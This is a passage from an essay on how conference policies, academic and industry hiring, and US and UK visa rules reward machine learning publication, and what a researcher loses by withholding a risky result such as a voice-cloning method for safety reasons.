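However, ICLR is a poor choice for researchers who may want to keep their results private for longer. It opens submissions to public discussion during review and later reveals the authors' names, even on rejected papers. An author who withdraws after the deadline, perhaps because she has learned of a serious misuse, can't remove the paper, and her name appears on it immediately. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers in the 2026 round.

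NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless the authors choose otherwise, and it forbids reviewers to share submissions or use their ideas before they are public. The researcher with the voice-cloning method can therefore submit on 6 May without posting a preprint, and her paper will stay confidential for the twenty weeks until the decision without any special arrangement. A rival's July preprint can't be a reason to reject her paper, because the preprint appeared after 1 March. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, everyone can see that she had the result by the May deadline, much as a deposit in the Protein Data Bank shows that a structural biologist finished before her rival's structure came out.

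But this works well only if NeurIPS accepts the paper. If it doesn't, she has no public date, and by the ICML deadline in January the rival's July preprint counts as prior work. Confidentiality also depends on reviewers' discretion and the reviewing system's security. During ICLR's 2026 round, someone exploited a flaw in that system and published the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of submissions.

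### A six-month delay, worked through

Now suppose she finishes the method on 1 May 2026 and keeps it from everyone, including reviewers, for six months. By 1 November she has missed the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May and the ICLR deadline on 25 September, and the next is ICML's on 22 January 2027. The six-month wait has delayed her conference submission by eight and a half months.

A researcher might withhold a method for six months, until about 1 November, and then submit it to ICML. If a rival posts the same method on arXiv on 1 August, the rival's paper will count against her. Assuming ICML keeps its two-month rule, only papers that appear after 22 November are concurrent with hers, so no rival paper from those six months would qualify.

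She would do much better if she finished on 15 March and waited until 15 September, because she would miss only NeurIPS and could submit to ICLR ten days later. Under the rule ICLR used in 2026, a rival's arXiv paper from June would not count against her, though a peer-reviewed paper from June would. With deadlines spaced as they are now, a six-month wait always includes either one or two of them, and the two outcomes are about equally common.

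Some biology journals protect late papers more directly, through a policy known as scoop protection. In *The Importance of Being Second* (2018), *PLOS Biology* promised to consider a paper that confirms or extends a rival's study if it is submitted within six months of the rival's publication. A conference instead counts back from its own deadline.

A six-month rule of this kind would protect her from the rival's 1 August paper until 1 February, so she could submit to ICML with ten days to spare. If the rival had published on 1 June, her protection would run out on 1 December, before ICML's deadline. A conference would have to offer almost nine months of protection to cover her whole delay. A journal without deadlines would need to offer only six, because she could submit on the day she stopped withholding her work.

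Such a rule could make a safety delay much less risky for the researcher's career. The public would lose little, because her silence no longer keeps the method secret once the rival has published. The protection matters earlier, when she is deciding whether to wait. In structural biology, much of the penalty for being scooped came from publishing in less prestigious journals, so a promise about acceptance might remove a good part of it. Readers could still give the rival more of the credit.

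Copying is a harder problem, because a machine learning researcher can sometimes repeat a rival's study from scratch in a few weeks and then claim that she had been holding the result back for safety. A biologist can rarely do this. A conference that offered six or nine months of protection would need dated evidence that the researcher had finished before her rival published. It would also have to decide whether a company that had kept a method quiet for commercial reasons deserved the same protection.

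## How much do publications count in admissions, hiring and promotion?

Universities and companies rarely tell applicants how many papers they need. Papers still help at most stages of a research career. The best evidence is for jobs at large technology companies. For students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate), having a first submission accepted at ICLR raised the chance of working at such a company by about 6 percentage points over the next few years.

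### Doctoral admission

Formal admission requirements for doctoral programs mostly concern degrees, grades and tests. Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. CS Admissions Requirements* lists 3.5 out of 4 as a desirable minimum grade average, and NYU's *PhD in Data Science* calls for coursework in calculus, probability, statistics and programming. American computer science departments generally don't require applicants to have published.

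Admissions committees look for promise as a researcher. The University of Washington wants "demonstrated research potential", and a language-processing group at Johns Hopkins University tells applicants in *What goes into my application material?* that its main question is whether they will excel at research. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) describes a paper in a prestigious venue as one sign of this. However, professors may not score publications separately. *How Applications are Evaluated*, a guide by computer science professors, says that evaluators at the University of Michigan mark each application from 1 to 6 on academic record, letters, experience, essays and overall quality. A publication presumably raises the mark for experience, and a supervisor can praise it in a letter.

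Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 doctoral applications in all fields to one large American university, which admitted 15% of them. They had no data on applicants' own papers, but they had other signs of research ability. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, those who had been through an undergraduate research programme were 8 percentage points more likely to be admitted. Having a recommender whose h-index was 50 higher was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of admission. The recommender's fame may not be the cause, since stronger students may work with better-known supervisors.

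*AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (2025), a report for the American Astronomical Society, found that 83% of the astronomy doctoral programmes that responded said most of the students they admit have no refereed paper, even as a co-author. Of the applicants surveyed, 93% got into a graduate school, though only 27% had a first-author paper. Yet applicants increasingly believe they need one. Like the structural biologists who overestimated the harm of being scooped, they may rush to publish because of a penalty that is smaller than they think. Machine learning departments could well be stricter than astronomy departments, since a student can finish a machine learning paper in a few months.

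Individual applicants' accounts show only that two papers don't guarantee a place. On The GradCafe, a site where applicants post their results, an anonymous applicant with near-perfect grades and two first-author papers reported being rejected by Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning programme in 2025. Another user with two NeurIPS papers got into the university's machine learning department in 2024, but thought that recommendation letters mattered most.

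### Internships and industry research posts

Many doctoral students spend a summer as research interns at a company, but nobody seems to have measured how much earlier papers help them get these internships. For permanent research posts, there is good evidence that papers matter, and companies often list them as a preferred qualification.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that, among people finishing a doctorate, each earlier AI paper was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting work at a top firm, an increase of about 9% over the average rate. The study followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. It defined top firms as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

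That correlation might exist only because people who want to work at Google also like to write AI papers. To separate the effect of the paper from the author's ambitions, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, which makes rejected submissions and their reviews public. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, excluding anyone already at a top firm. Accepted and rejected authors differed in many ways, so the researchers gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in reviewer ratings, education, publications and job history. They then compared how the two groups' careers changed after the decision.

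| Position before the first ICLR submission | Effect of acceptance on the chance of working at a top firm |
|---|---|
| Student or postdoc | 5.7 points |
| Employee of another company | 4.2 points |
| Academic, other than students and postdocs | about 2 points |

For students and postdocs, the effect grew from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later. The 9.4-point effect is much larger than the 0.7 points for an average AI paper, probably because ICLR is one of the most selective conferences and people had up to three years to change jobs.

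Some of the effect may still reflect better work, since even after the weighting, the accepted papers had an average rating 0.38 points higher on the ten-point scale. But the comparison probably understates what a researcher loses by withholding a paper, because the rejected papers were still public and could be submitted elsewhere.

A researcher without an accepted paper may miss the chance to meet recruiters. Companies pay $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor ICLR and get a booth, and many also hold recruiting events there. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point. They found no such rise for companies that had sponsored the conference in the year before or the year after, which suggests that meeting people there helped a little.

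### Faculty posts and tenure

Doctoral graduates with AI papers were less likely than others to start on the tenure track, the path to a permanent professorship, while those with papers in other areas of computer science were more likely to stay in academia. Companies hire away many of the people who write AI papers, which could explain the difference even if universities value those papers as much as others. Of those who finished doctorates in 2005, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and 5% were at a top firm. For 2020 graduates, the shares were 15% and 11%.

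The effect of an ICLR acceptance also differed between men and women. Female students and postdocs were about 7 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track one to two years after an acceptance, but they saw no lasting gain at top firms. Male students and postdocs showed the reverse pattern. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain some of this difference. The sample had only 728 women, so the size of their gain is uncertain.

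A longer publication record can help a candidate even when selectors set no minimum. *What Does a Successful Postdoctoral Fellowship Publication Record Look Like?* (2018) counted the papers of astronomers who had won fellowships and found a wide range, with no sign of a cutoff.

American universities usually decide on tenure after about six years, and they ask senior researchers elsewhere for confidential letters about the candidate's work. They seldom require a set number of papers. Miserocchi and colleagues cite evidence that publications help economists get tenure, but comparable figures for machine learning are hard to find. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that universities should also reward professors for advising governments, maintaining open-source software and helping non-profit groups. Under such a policy, a professor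 who held back a voice-cloning method and instead helped officials prepare for it would get credit for that help.

### Why selectors count papers

Selectors have many applications and little time. In the guide to admissions, a new professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes going through the essays and letters in about 100 applications, then shortlisting 20 people, interviewing 10 and making 4 offers. Professors comparing applicants often reduce each to a sentence, and a published paper fits easily into one. The guide gives the example of choosing between someone who has published a study and someone with teaching experience "but no submitted research work". Competition for places has also grown. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that major American research universities accepted 15% fewer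 doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for the year before.

An employer can use acceptance at a selective conference as a quick signal, because three or four reviewers have already read the paper. The signal is noisy, though, because reviewers often disagree. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, a second round of reviewing rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

Counting several papers reduces the role of luck. Suppose a conference accepts 40% of a strong researcher's papers and 25% of a weaker one's. One acceptance from one submission should raise an employer's odds that the author is strong by a factor of 1.6, and three acceptances from three submissions should raise them by a factor of about 4. But employers usually see only the acceptances, so a count also favours people who submit a lot. Universities like large totals too. *Illinois AI research among the top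 five most-published at NeurIPS 2025* (Altmyer, 2026) advertises almost 100 conference papers by the University of Illinois's language-processing researchers.

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments and laboratories, has argued against relying on publication counts. Its 2015 memo *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* recommends that committees judge applicants for junior faculty posts on their best one or two publications and candidates for tenure on three to five.

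This advice would help a researcher who withholds a routine paper, since the committee wouldn't have considered it. But it could hurt one who withholds her most striking result, because she would lose half of what the committee planned to read. A result that is dangerous because it works unusually well is quite likely to be among its author's best.

### The "100 times" figure

Sanders and Schneier also describe an "AI brain drain" from universities. They write that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. The figure comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), whose model uses data from OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers.

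The two groups compared differ in both age and citations. If being younger and being highly cited each made a researcher ten times more likely to leave, the combined figure would be 100. The true split could be very different, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of citations. A ratio can also be large when the starting chance is tiny. If an average veteran had a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving in a given year, a chance 100 times as high would be 1 in 20.

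Companies may also want these people for reasons other than their citations. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study with two of the same authors, found that researchers working on deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, were much more likely to move to industry. Papers on deep learning also attract many citations, so a company that wanted deep learning skills would have hired many highly cited people even if it never looked at citation counts.

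In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on 42,000 AI researchers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, young researchers accounted for the rise in moves to industry, and many of them went to large, long-established firms.

For a researcher deciding whether to withhold one paper, the ICLR study is a much better guide than the "100 times" figure. Before any weighting, authors whose papers were accepted moved to top firms about one and a half times as often as those whose papers were rejected. The "100 times" figure compares people at opposite ends of a range, and a single paper rarely moves anyone that far.

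### One missing paper for a student and for a professor

Withholding one paper removes a third of the record of a student who has three, but only half of one per cent of the record of a professor who has 200. It might lower the student's h-index from 3 to 2 and the professor's from 60 to 59.

The student also loses more if selectors ignore totals and look for one outstanding paper. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being outstanding, independently of the others. The student has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of at least one outstanding paper with three papers, and a 19% chance with two. The professor is almost certain to have one either way.

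The measured effects agree with this, at least in percentage points. An ICLR acceptance did more for students and postdocs than for established academics, and in structural biology, novices lost about twice as large a share of their later citations as veterans did after being scooped. The ICLR difference is less clear in relative terms. Academics of all ranks had about a 0.7% chance of moving to a top firm in a typical year, or roughly 2% over three years, so a gain of 2 points would roughly double the three-year chance, which may be as large a proportional gain as students get. But an established academic who misses such a job usually still has a post, while a graduating student may not.

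Delay is also riskier for a student than for a professor, because a student often needs the paper by a certain date, while a professor can usually list it a year later. Applications for Georgia Tech's doctorate, for example, are due on 15 December. An applicant who submitted her paper to NeurIPS in May has the decision by then, but one who withheld it until November can list only a preprint.

Withholding a typical paper therefore hurts junior researchers most, though a professor who withheld the most important discovery of their career would lose far more than half of one per cent. When a professor and a student write a paper together, the professor usually has more say over whether to publish it and much less to lose by withholding it. The professor may withhold it too readily, which hurts the student, or publish it against their own judgement because the student needs it.

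### Letters, prizes and confidential evaluation

A letter of recommendation is the most practical substitute for a paper, especially in doctoral admissions. In the astronomy survey, 97% of programmes called letters an important part of their review. A supervisor who has seen the withheld result can write, without explaining the method, that the student found something important and chose not to publish it. Professors also recommend students to one another informally, and according to the admissions guide, such a recommendation will probably get an application read.

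The reader of a recommendation letter has to trust its writer. Withholding a paper therefore probably hurts a student with a famous supervisor less than an equally good student whose supervisor nobody on the committee knows. A published paper lets strangers judge the work for themselves, so it matters most to students without such connections.

Prizes are less useful, because juries mostly reward work that is already public. A jury could inspect a withheld result in private and honour the researcher for restraint, but employers would learn little about her ability unless the jury announced what she had found, which would show others that it was possible.

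Universities already ask for confidential letters when they decide on tenure, and they could ask some of the letter writers to read a withheld manuscript under an agreement not to share it. This is feasible because a tenure case concerns one person and the reviewers have weeks or months. A professor with 100 applications to read has no time for it, so confidential evaluation is hardest to arrange for the students who need it most.

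A conference could solve this problem by reviewing a dangerous paper in confidence and certifying that it met the usual standard. Employers would then get the same signal as from an ordinary acceptance, without having to read the paper. The author would still get no citations, because nobody else could use the work.

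## How do visa rules reward publication?

A foreign researcher who wants to work in the United States may need publications to get a visa or green card as well as a job. The country reserves some visas and green cards for people who can prove that others in their field recognise their work, and papers and citations are among the easiest kinds of evidence to collect. An engineer who has never published can also qualify, but depends much more on their employer's help.

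### Four routes for researchers

The O-1A is a temporary US visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics, and an employer normally petitions for the applicant. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these cases, requires applicants to be among the small percentage of people at the very top of their field, according to the *O-1 Beneficiaries* chapter of its policy manual (2025). USCIS revised this guidance in January 2025, after an executive order called for clearer immigration routes for AI experts, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Updated USCIS Guidance for O Visa Petition Adjudications* (2025).

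The EB-1A green card has a similar standard but grants permanent residence. The manual's chapter *Extraordinary Ability* (2025) explains that a researcher can petition for it herself, without a job offer, even early in her career.

The EB-1B green card is for outstanding professors and researchers. It requires international recognition in an academic field, at least three years of teaching or research experience, and a tenure-track or comparable research job, which may be at a private company, according to Brandeis University's *EB-1B Outstanding Researcher or Professor*.

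People with advanced degrees can also get a green card through a job, but the government must usually certify the position first, as USCIS's *Advanced Degree or Exceptional Ability* (2025) explains. A national interest waiver removes the need for the job offer and the certification. To get one, the applicant has to show that her proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well positioned to advance it, and that waiving the usual requirements would on balance benefit the country. These criteria don't mention papers, but a strong publication record is an obvious way to show that she is well positioned to advance the work.

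### Which criteria papers satisfy

For an O-1A, a researcher needs either a major international award, such as a Nobel Prize, or evidence under at least three of eight criteria. The EB-1A uses the same eight criteria, worded slightly differently, and adds two for artists and performers. The EB-1B requires evidence under at least two of six criteria. NAFSA's *8 CFR 204.5* reproduces the regulation that lists those six.

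| Criterion | Routes | Evidence from papers or reviewing | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards for excellence | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Some dissertation and conference awards | A team prize |
| Membership that requires outstanding achievement | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Fellowship of a scientific society | Fellowship of an engineering society |
| Published material about the person's work | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Articles that discuss the work at length | Press coverage |
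| Judging the work of others | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Reviewing for conferences or journals | Reviewing government grant applications |
| Important original contributions | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Highly cited papers | Patents, commercial use, experts' letters |
| Scholarly articles | O-1A, EB-1A, EB-1B | Journal and conference papers | Sometimes a presentation at a major trade show |
| Leading or critical role | O-1A, EB-1A | None needed | A detailed letter from the employer |
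| High pay | O-1A, EB-1A | None needed | Pay records or a job offer, with salary surveys |

The EB-1B has no criterion for pay or for a critical role, so it is the route that favours published researchers most.

A single paper can help with several criteria. It is evidence of authorship, its citations can show that the researcher's contribution was important, and conferences are more likely to ask published researchers to review. For the O-1A, any listed author can use a paper, whatever her place in the author order, without showing that anyone has cited it. USCIS says that scholarly articles are normally peer-reviewed, so a preprint is weaker evidence than a published conference paper.

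These criteria do not require a researcher to release her code or model. The researcher with the voice-cloning method could therefore publish a paper without the code and still use the paper in her petition. She would lose one kind of evidence, because the O-1A guidance also accepts contributions to software repositories that have had a significant impact on the field.

She might get some credit for a result she doesn't publish. For the O-1A, USCIS accepts a letter from an interested government agency that explains in detail why a person's work matters to the field. If she reported her method privately to an agency that deals with fraud, and the agency could describe the method's importance without revealing how it works, the letter would be evidence of an original contribution. The letter probably wouldn't be enough for the petition, because she would still need to meet two other criteria.

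Patents are less useful as visa evidence for a researcher who wants secrecy, because they have to explain how the invention works. If her patent application is still pending, she will generally need further evidence that the work is original, such as detailed reference letters.

### Why three criteria may not be enough

In O-1A and EB-1A cases, the officer first checks whether the evidence meets the minimum number of criteria. If it does, the officer considers all the evidence together and decides whether the person is near the top of the field and has sustained national or international acclaim.

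In the first step of an EB-1A review, publishing scholarly articles in professional publications satisfies the authorship criterion "regardless of the caliber". Judging other people's work satisfies the judging criterion in the same way. The quality of a paper matters much more in the second step, when the officer asks whether the articles or reviewing put the person among the few at the top of their field.

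The EB-1A guidance's examples of evidence that can help an applicant include papers in highly ranked journals or conference proceedings, a high h-index for the field, work at leading institutions, unsolicited invitations to speak at major conferences, and competitive government research grants. Publishing helps directly with the first two and indirectly with the rest. High pay isn't among the examples, although officers must consider any relevant evidence.

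USCIS gives some weight to letters of support in an EB-1A case, but it says they should not be the cornerstone and expects documents to back up their claims. It also expects a person with real acclaim to be known well beyond her own acquaintances. This is a serious obstacle for anyone whose best work is secret, because the people who know about it are mostly colleagues.

However, an officer can't refuse a petition just because one kind of evidence is missing. In the manual's example, an officer thinks an extraordinary person should have had articles written about her. If she has met three other criteria and the evidence as a whole shows that she is extraordinary, the officer can't refuse her petition for lack of such articles.

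### A published postdoc and an unpublished engineer

Suppose a postdoc has ten papers at leading machine learning conferences, with 600 citations in total, and has reviewed for NeurIPS. Her pay is ordinary and she has won no prizes. Suppose also that an engineer at a frontier lab has no papers, patents or public code. He earns far more than most people in his field, and his employer is willing to write a detailed letter about his part in training its main model.

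| Criterion | Postdoc | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | No | No |
| Selective membership | No | No |
| Published material about the person's work | No | Possibly |
| Judging others' work | Yes | No |
| Important original contributions | Probably | Possibly |
| Scholarly articles | Yes | No |
| Leading or critical role | No | Yes |
| High pay | No | Yes |

Each can easily document two criteria and needs a third. For the third, the postdoc will probably rely on her original contributions. She can compare her citations with those of others in the field and ask experts to explain why the work matters. Ordinary citations don't count as published material about her, since the O-1A guidance excludes passing references.

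The engineer could also try to show an original contribution, but it must be important to the field, not only to his company. A training method that other labs haven't seen can hardly have influenced their research. He could point to the model's commercial success, but he would have to show that his own work mattered to it, and the letter may have to be vague about a trade secret.

The press coverage criterion may be easier to meet. USCIS accepts material about a team's work if it names the person or other evidence documents his significant role. A long article about how the lab built its model might therefore qualify, together with a letter from the employer describing his role. An article mainly about the company probably wouldn't.

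The engineer can also argue that the authorship criterion doesn't suit his job. USCIS allows comparable evidence in such cases, such as a presentation at a major trade show by someone in industry, but this engineer has presented nothing in public. He would do better to volunteer as a reviewer for a government research programme, if one will take him, because he could meet the judging criterion that way without disclosing anything.

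If both pass the first step, the second is easier for the postdoc. Her citations show that strangers have read and used her papers. The engineer has to persuade an officer that he has national or international acclaim even though his work is unknown outside his company. His pay and position help, but much of his evidence comes from an employer that wants to keep him.

The postdoc's advantage over the engineer is greater for an EB-1B. She already meets two of its six criteria, though she would also need three years of experience and an offer of a suitable long-term post. The engineer's two strongest criteria aren't among the six. Either could seek a national interest waiver if they have an advanced degree, and this may be the better green card route for the engineer because it doesn't require him to prove acclaim.

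Suppose 350 of the postdoc's 600 citations are to her voice-cloning paper. If she had withheld it, she would still meet the authorship and reviewing criteria, but with 250 citations her claim to an important contribution would be doubtful. A doctoral student who withheld her only paper might also fail the authorship criterion.

A visa can also set a deadline, as a job application does. If a researcher's permission to work ends in spring, a paper she delays until summer may come too late to support her petition.

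### Changes in 2026

USCIS adopted the two-step assessment in a 2010 memo, after a federal appeals court suggested that officers should judge the overall merits separately. In January 2026, a federal court in Nebraska ruled in *Mukherji v. Miller* that the agency had introduced the assessment unlawfully. The petitioner had met five of the ten EB-1A criteria, but USCIS refused her at the second step, according to *Federal Court Relies on Loper Bright to Overturn EB-1 Denial* on Cyrus Mehta's blog.

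According to Gibney Anthony & Flaherty's *Federal Court Pushes Back on USCIS EB-1A Adjudication Framework*, the ruling binds only the parties to the case, though other courts may find it persuasive. Davidson's *DHS Withdraws Employment-Based Green Card Reform Plan* reports that USCIS appealed and then dropped the appeal. The agency had also planned a regulation to clarify the evidence for these green cards, but withdrew it before publishing a draft. Davidson advises applicants to assume that the two-step assessment still applies.

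If more courts rejected the second step, the number of criteria a person met would matter more and the influence of her papers would matter less. Someone with a few obscure papers and some reviewing would already meet two of the three criteria she needed. The engineer would be just as close, despite having published nothing. Removing the second step could therefore help both people who publish routine work and people who don't publish.

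The H-1B visa doesn't require acclaim, so a researcher can get one without any papers. There are 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for each until September 2025, when President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new visas. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 fee as a tax that Congress had not authorised. In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

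In September 2026 Trump extended the order imposing the fee for another year, but the government still could not collect it (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). The government's appeal and a separate case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce were still pending. No later ruling seems to have changed this by early December.

If the courts restored the fee, more employers would have reason to try the O-1A, and their recruits would have more reason to publish. The effect would probably be stronger at universities and small companies than at frontier labs, because $100,000 is little compared with what frontier labs pay senior researchers. The order exempts renewals and people already in the United States on student visas, so a foreign student finishing an American doctorate could still move to an H-1B without her employer paying the fee.

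### The British alternative

The United Kingdom leaves more of the judgement to scientific bodies and employers. In 2025, most applicants for its Global Talent visa needed an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society or the Royal Academy of Engineering. A researcher offered a senior post at an approved university or institute could get this endorsement through a faster procedure.

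Papers still matter under this system because a researcher usually needs them to win the post. But a university could read a withheld paper in confidence and then offer her a job, without the government having to assess the paper. In the American system, even after such an offer, she may have to prove her acclaim again to an immigration officer who has never seen the paper.

### From the rules to researchers' decisions

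American visa rules clearly make papers valuable to foreign researchers. The rules may also lead researchers to publish more, or sooner, but this is an inference from the rules, and many of the same people would publish anyway to get a job.

A study could test this inference by following researchers before and after they receive green cards and comparing them with citizens at the same career stage and in the same kind of job. If visa pressure matters, the new green card holders should become more willing to delay or withhold papers. The study would have to account for job changes, since a green card also makes it easier to leave a university for a company that restricts publication.

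The pressure to publish is probably strongest for someone with few papers, an ordinary salary and a visa that is about to expire. It is weaker for a permanent resident, and for an engineer whose employer can document his pay and role. A lab can also avoid the problem by employing people abroad. Reuters reports that Alphabet, one of the largest users of H-1B visas, has moved to expand in India as US visa procedures have changed.

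## What must authors release to get a paper accepted?

The main machine learning conferences don't require authors to release code or trained models with an ordinary paper. They do want other researchers to be able to check the paper's claims, and reviewers may mark it down if nobody can. If a paper introduces a new dataset, NeurIPS requires its authors to publish the data.

### The rules at each venue

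NeurIPS has a main track and a separate Evaluations & Datasets track for papers about data and testing methods. The ACL conferences share one reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. The table gives the 2026 rules for each venue except ICLR, whose rules are for the 2027 conference. Desk rejection means that the organisers reject a paper without a full review.

| Venue | Mandatory | Encouraged | What can count against a paper | Exceptions |
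|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | A checklist, and some way to reproduce or verify the results | Code and data | No way to check the results; no code where code is the main contribution | A justified "no" on code; controlled access to risky models |
| NeurIPS datasets track | New datasets; code if the main contribution is a tool | Other code | Missing or inaccessible material, which can mean desk rejection | Restricted access for the public good; a private test set |
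| ICML | No code or model | Code | Results that are hard to reproduce; code that is hard to get | None in the author instructions |
| ICLR | No code or model | Code; statements on ethics and reproducibility | Possible breaches of the code of ethics | Authors can show code to reviewers and area chairs only |
| ACL venues | A checklist and a section on limitations | Software and data | Unexplained gaps; poor reproducibility | A justified "no" |

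In the NeurIPS main track, authors answer 16 checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. They may answer "no" on open code and data, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. NeurIPS is stricter about whether the paper contains everything needed to reproduce the main results, and warns that reviewers will view a "no" on that question unfavorably. If the contribution is a new algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. If it is a new model, authors should either give other researchers access, which may be limited to registered users, for example, or explain how to rebuild it. The same rules apply whether they are withholding the model for safety or to protect a company's secrets.

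The NeurIPS datasets track requires authors to show new datasets to reviewers at submission and to publish them by the deadline for final versions. NeurIPS (2026) allows some narrow exceptions. Authors may keep a test set private so that future models can't train on it, provided the public data are still the paper's main contribution. They may also restrict access for the public good, as with sensitive medical data, but the application process must be quick, stay in place for many years and be open to a large section of the public. The model for this is PhysioNet, a medical data archive that gives access to anyone who takes a course on its rules and agrees to follow them. This process helps protect patients' privacy, but a dishonest applicant could still complete it and get the data.

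ICML gives the least reassurance to authors who are wary of releasing code. It considers the "easy availability of code" in its decisions, and its author instructions include no exception for safety or trade secrets. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) accepts that code may be proprietary, but it expects authors to describe the algorithm well enough for others to write their own version.

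An author may want to show the code only to reviewers. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submitted code confidential. ICML also forbids its reviewers to share submissions, but it publishes the supplementary files of accepted papers. At ICLR, code uploaded with a paper becomes public even if the paper is rejected. ICLR therefore suggests posting a link to the code in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can see.

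ACL authors also complete a checklist. A justified "no" isn't grounds for rejection, but since December 2024 ACL Rolling Review has been able to desk-reject papers for misleading answers or missing explanations. It tells reviewers to check whether the code and data will be public and, if not, whether the authors have given a sufficient reason.

### Where the checklists came from

NeurIPS began its reproducibility programme in 2019 to make published results more reliable. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on submitting code, a community-wide challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. The current NeurIPS checklist also covers research ethics, harm to society and safeguards against misuse. The ACL checklist draws heavily on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

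At first, many authors shared code only after acceptance. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites figures for NeurIPS 2019, where authors reported including code with 39% of submissions, but reviewers who checked reported only 28%. Among the final versions of accepted papers, 74% had links to code, compared with 64% at ICML that year.

Sharing then became more common. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined experimental papers from five conferences and found that the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

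The trend now seems to have reversed. *Position* (2026), which argues for making results easier to verify, found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell markedly in 2025 at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. The decline at ICLR began in 2023. The share of papers with public model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fell less sharply. Papers on experimental topics were becoming more common, so a shift towards theory doesn't explain the fall in code sharing. Greater concern about misuse might have contributed, but so might commercial secrecy or a lack of time to tidy up code.

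These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. *Paper2Code* (2025) found code for 19.5% of the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. It counted a paper only if its arXiv abstract contained a link to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so it missed papers with the link elsewhere.

### When caution looks like a defect

When authors withhold a model, reviewers can't run it and so have less evidence for the paper's claims. They can fairly mark the paper down for this, whatever the authors' reason for withholding the model.

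Papers are much harder to check without their code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* relies on earlier estimates that other researchers can reproduce 86% of papers that share code and data, but only 33% of those that share data alone. Authors who share code may also be more careful, so the code may not account for the whole gap. The researcher with the voice-cloning method withholds her code to make her work harder for fraudsters to reproduce, but that will also slow down honest researchers who want to check it.

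On the 2025 version of the ACL Rolling Review form, a paper that depends on data unavailable outside the authors' institution gets 2 out of 5 for reproducibility. A paper without usable software gets 1 out of 5 for software, and the form has no separate score for software withheld for a good reason. Reviewers can still recommend the paper, but reproducibility is one of the main criteria even for Findings, the ACL's series for sound papers that don't reach the main conference.

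Defenders can reply that these rules already allow for restraint. NeurIPS asks authors to put safeguards on risky models. Authors who find a security weakness in a system must follow its owner's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm.

Magnusson and colleagues' own data give this reply some support. They analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021, and found that authors reported linking to code in 46% of submissions. At the two conferences for which they had reviewers' scores, reviewers rated submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest gap for any checklist item. But across all four conferences, submissions with and without code had nearly the same acceptance rate.

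Reviewers therefore seem to have noticed missing code without often rejecting papers because of it. But the comparison doesn't adjust for paper quality, so reviewers may have penalized missing code in papers that were strong enough to be accepted anyway. It also can't show how reviewers respond when authors withhold code for safety reasons, because the study didn't separate authors by their reasons for withholding it.

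Ethics review is less help to a cautious author, because it is better suited to stopping a harmful paper than to excusing an incomplete one. At NeurIPS, reviewers and area chairs can flag a worrying paper for ethics reviewers, who send comments to the people judging it. An ethics reviewer could write that the authors were right to withhold their model, but can't make anyone raise a score. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The ACL Ethics Committee's *ethical review recommendations* also allow ordinary reviewers to reject papers for ethical reasons.

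Public examples of conferences applying these exceptions are hard to find. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but rejected papers usually stay private, so outsiders would probably never know if reviewers turned one down because its authors had withheld a model. The makers of the poker program Pluribus published in *Science* while releasing only pseudocode, but a journal's decision is weak evidence of what a conference would do.

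### Does releasing code bring more citations?

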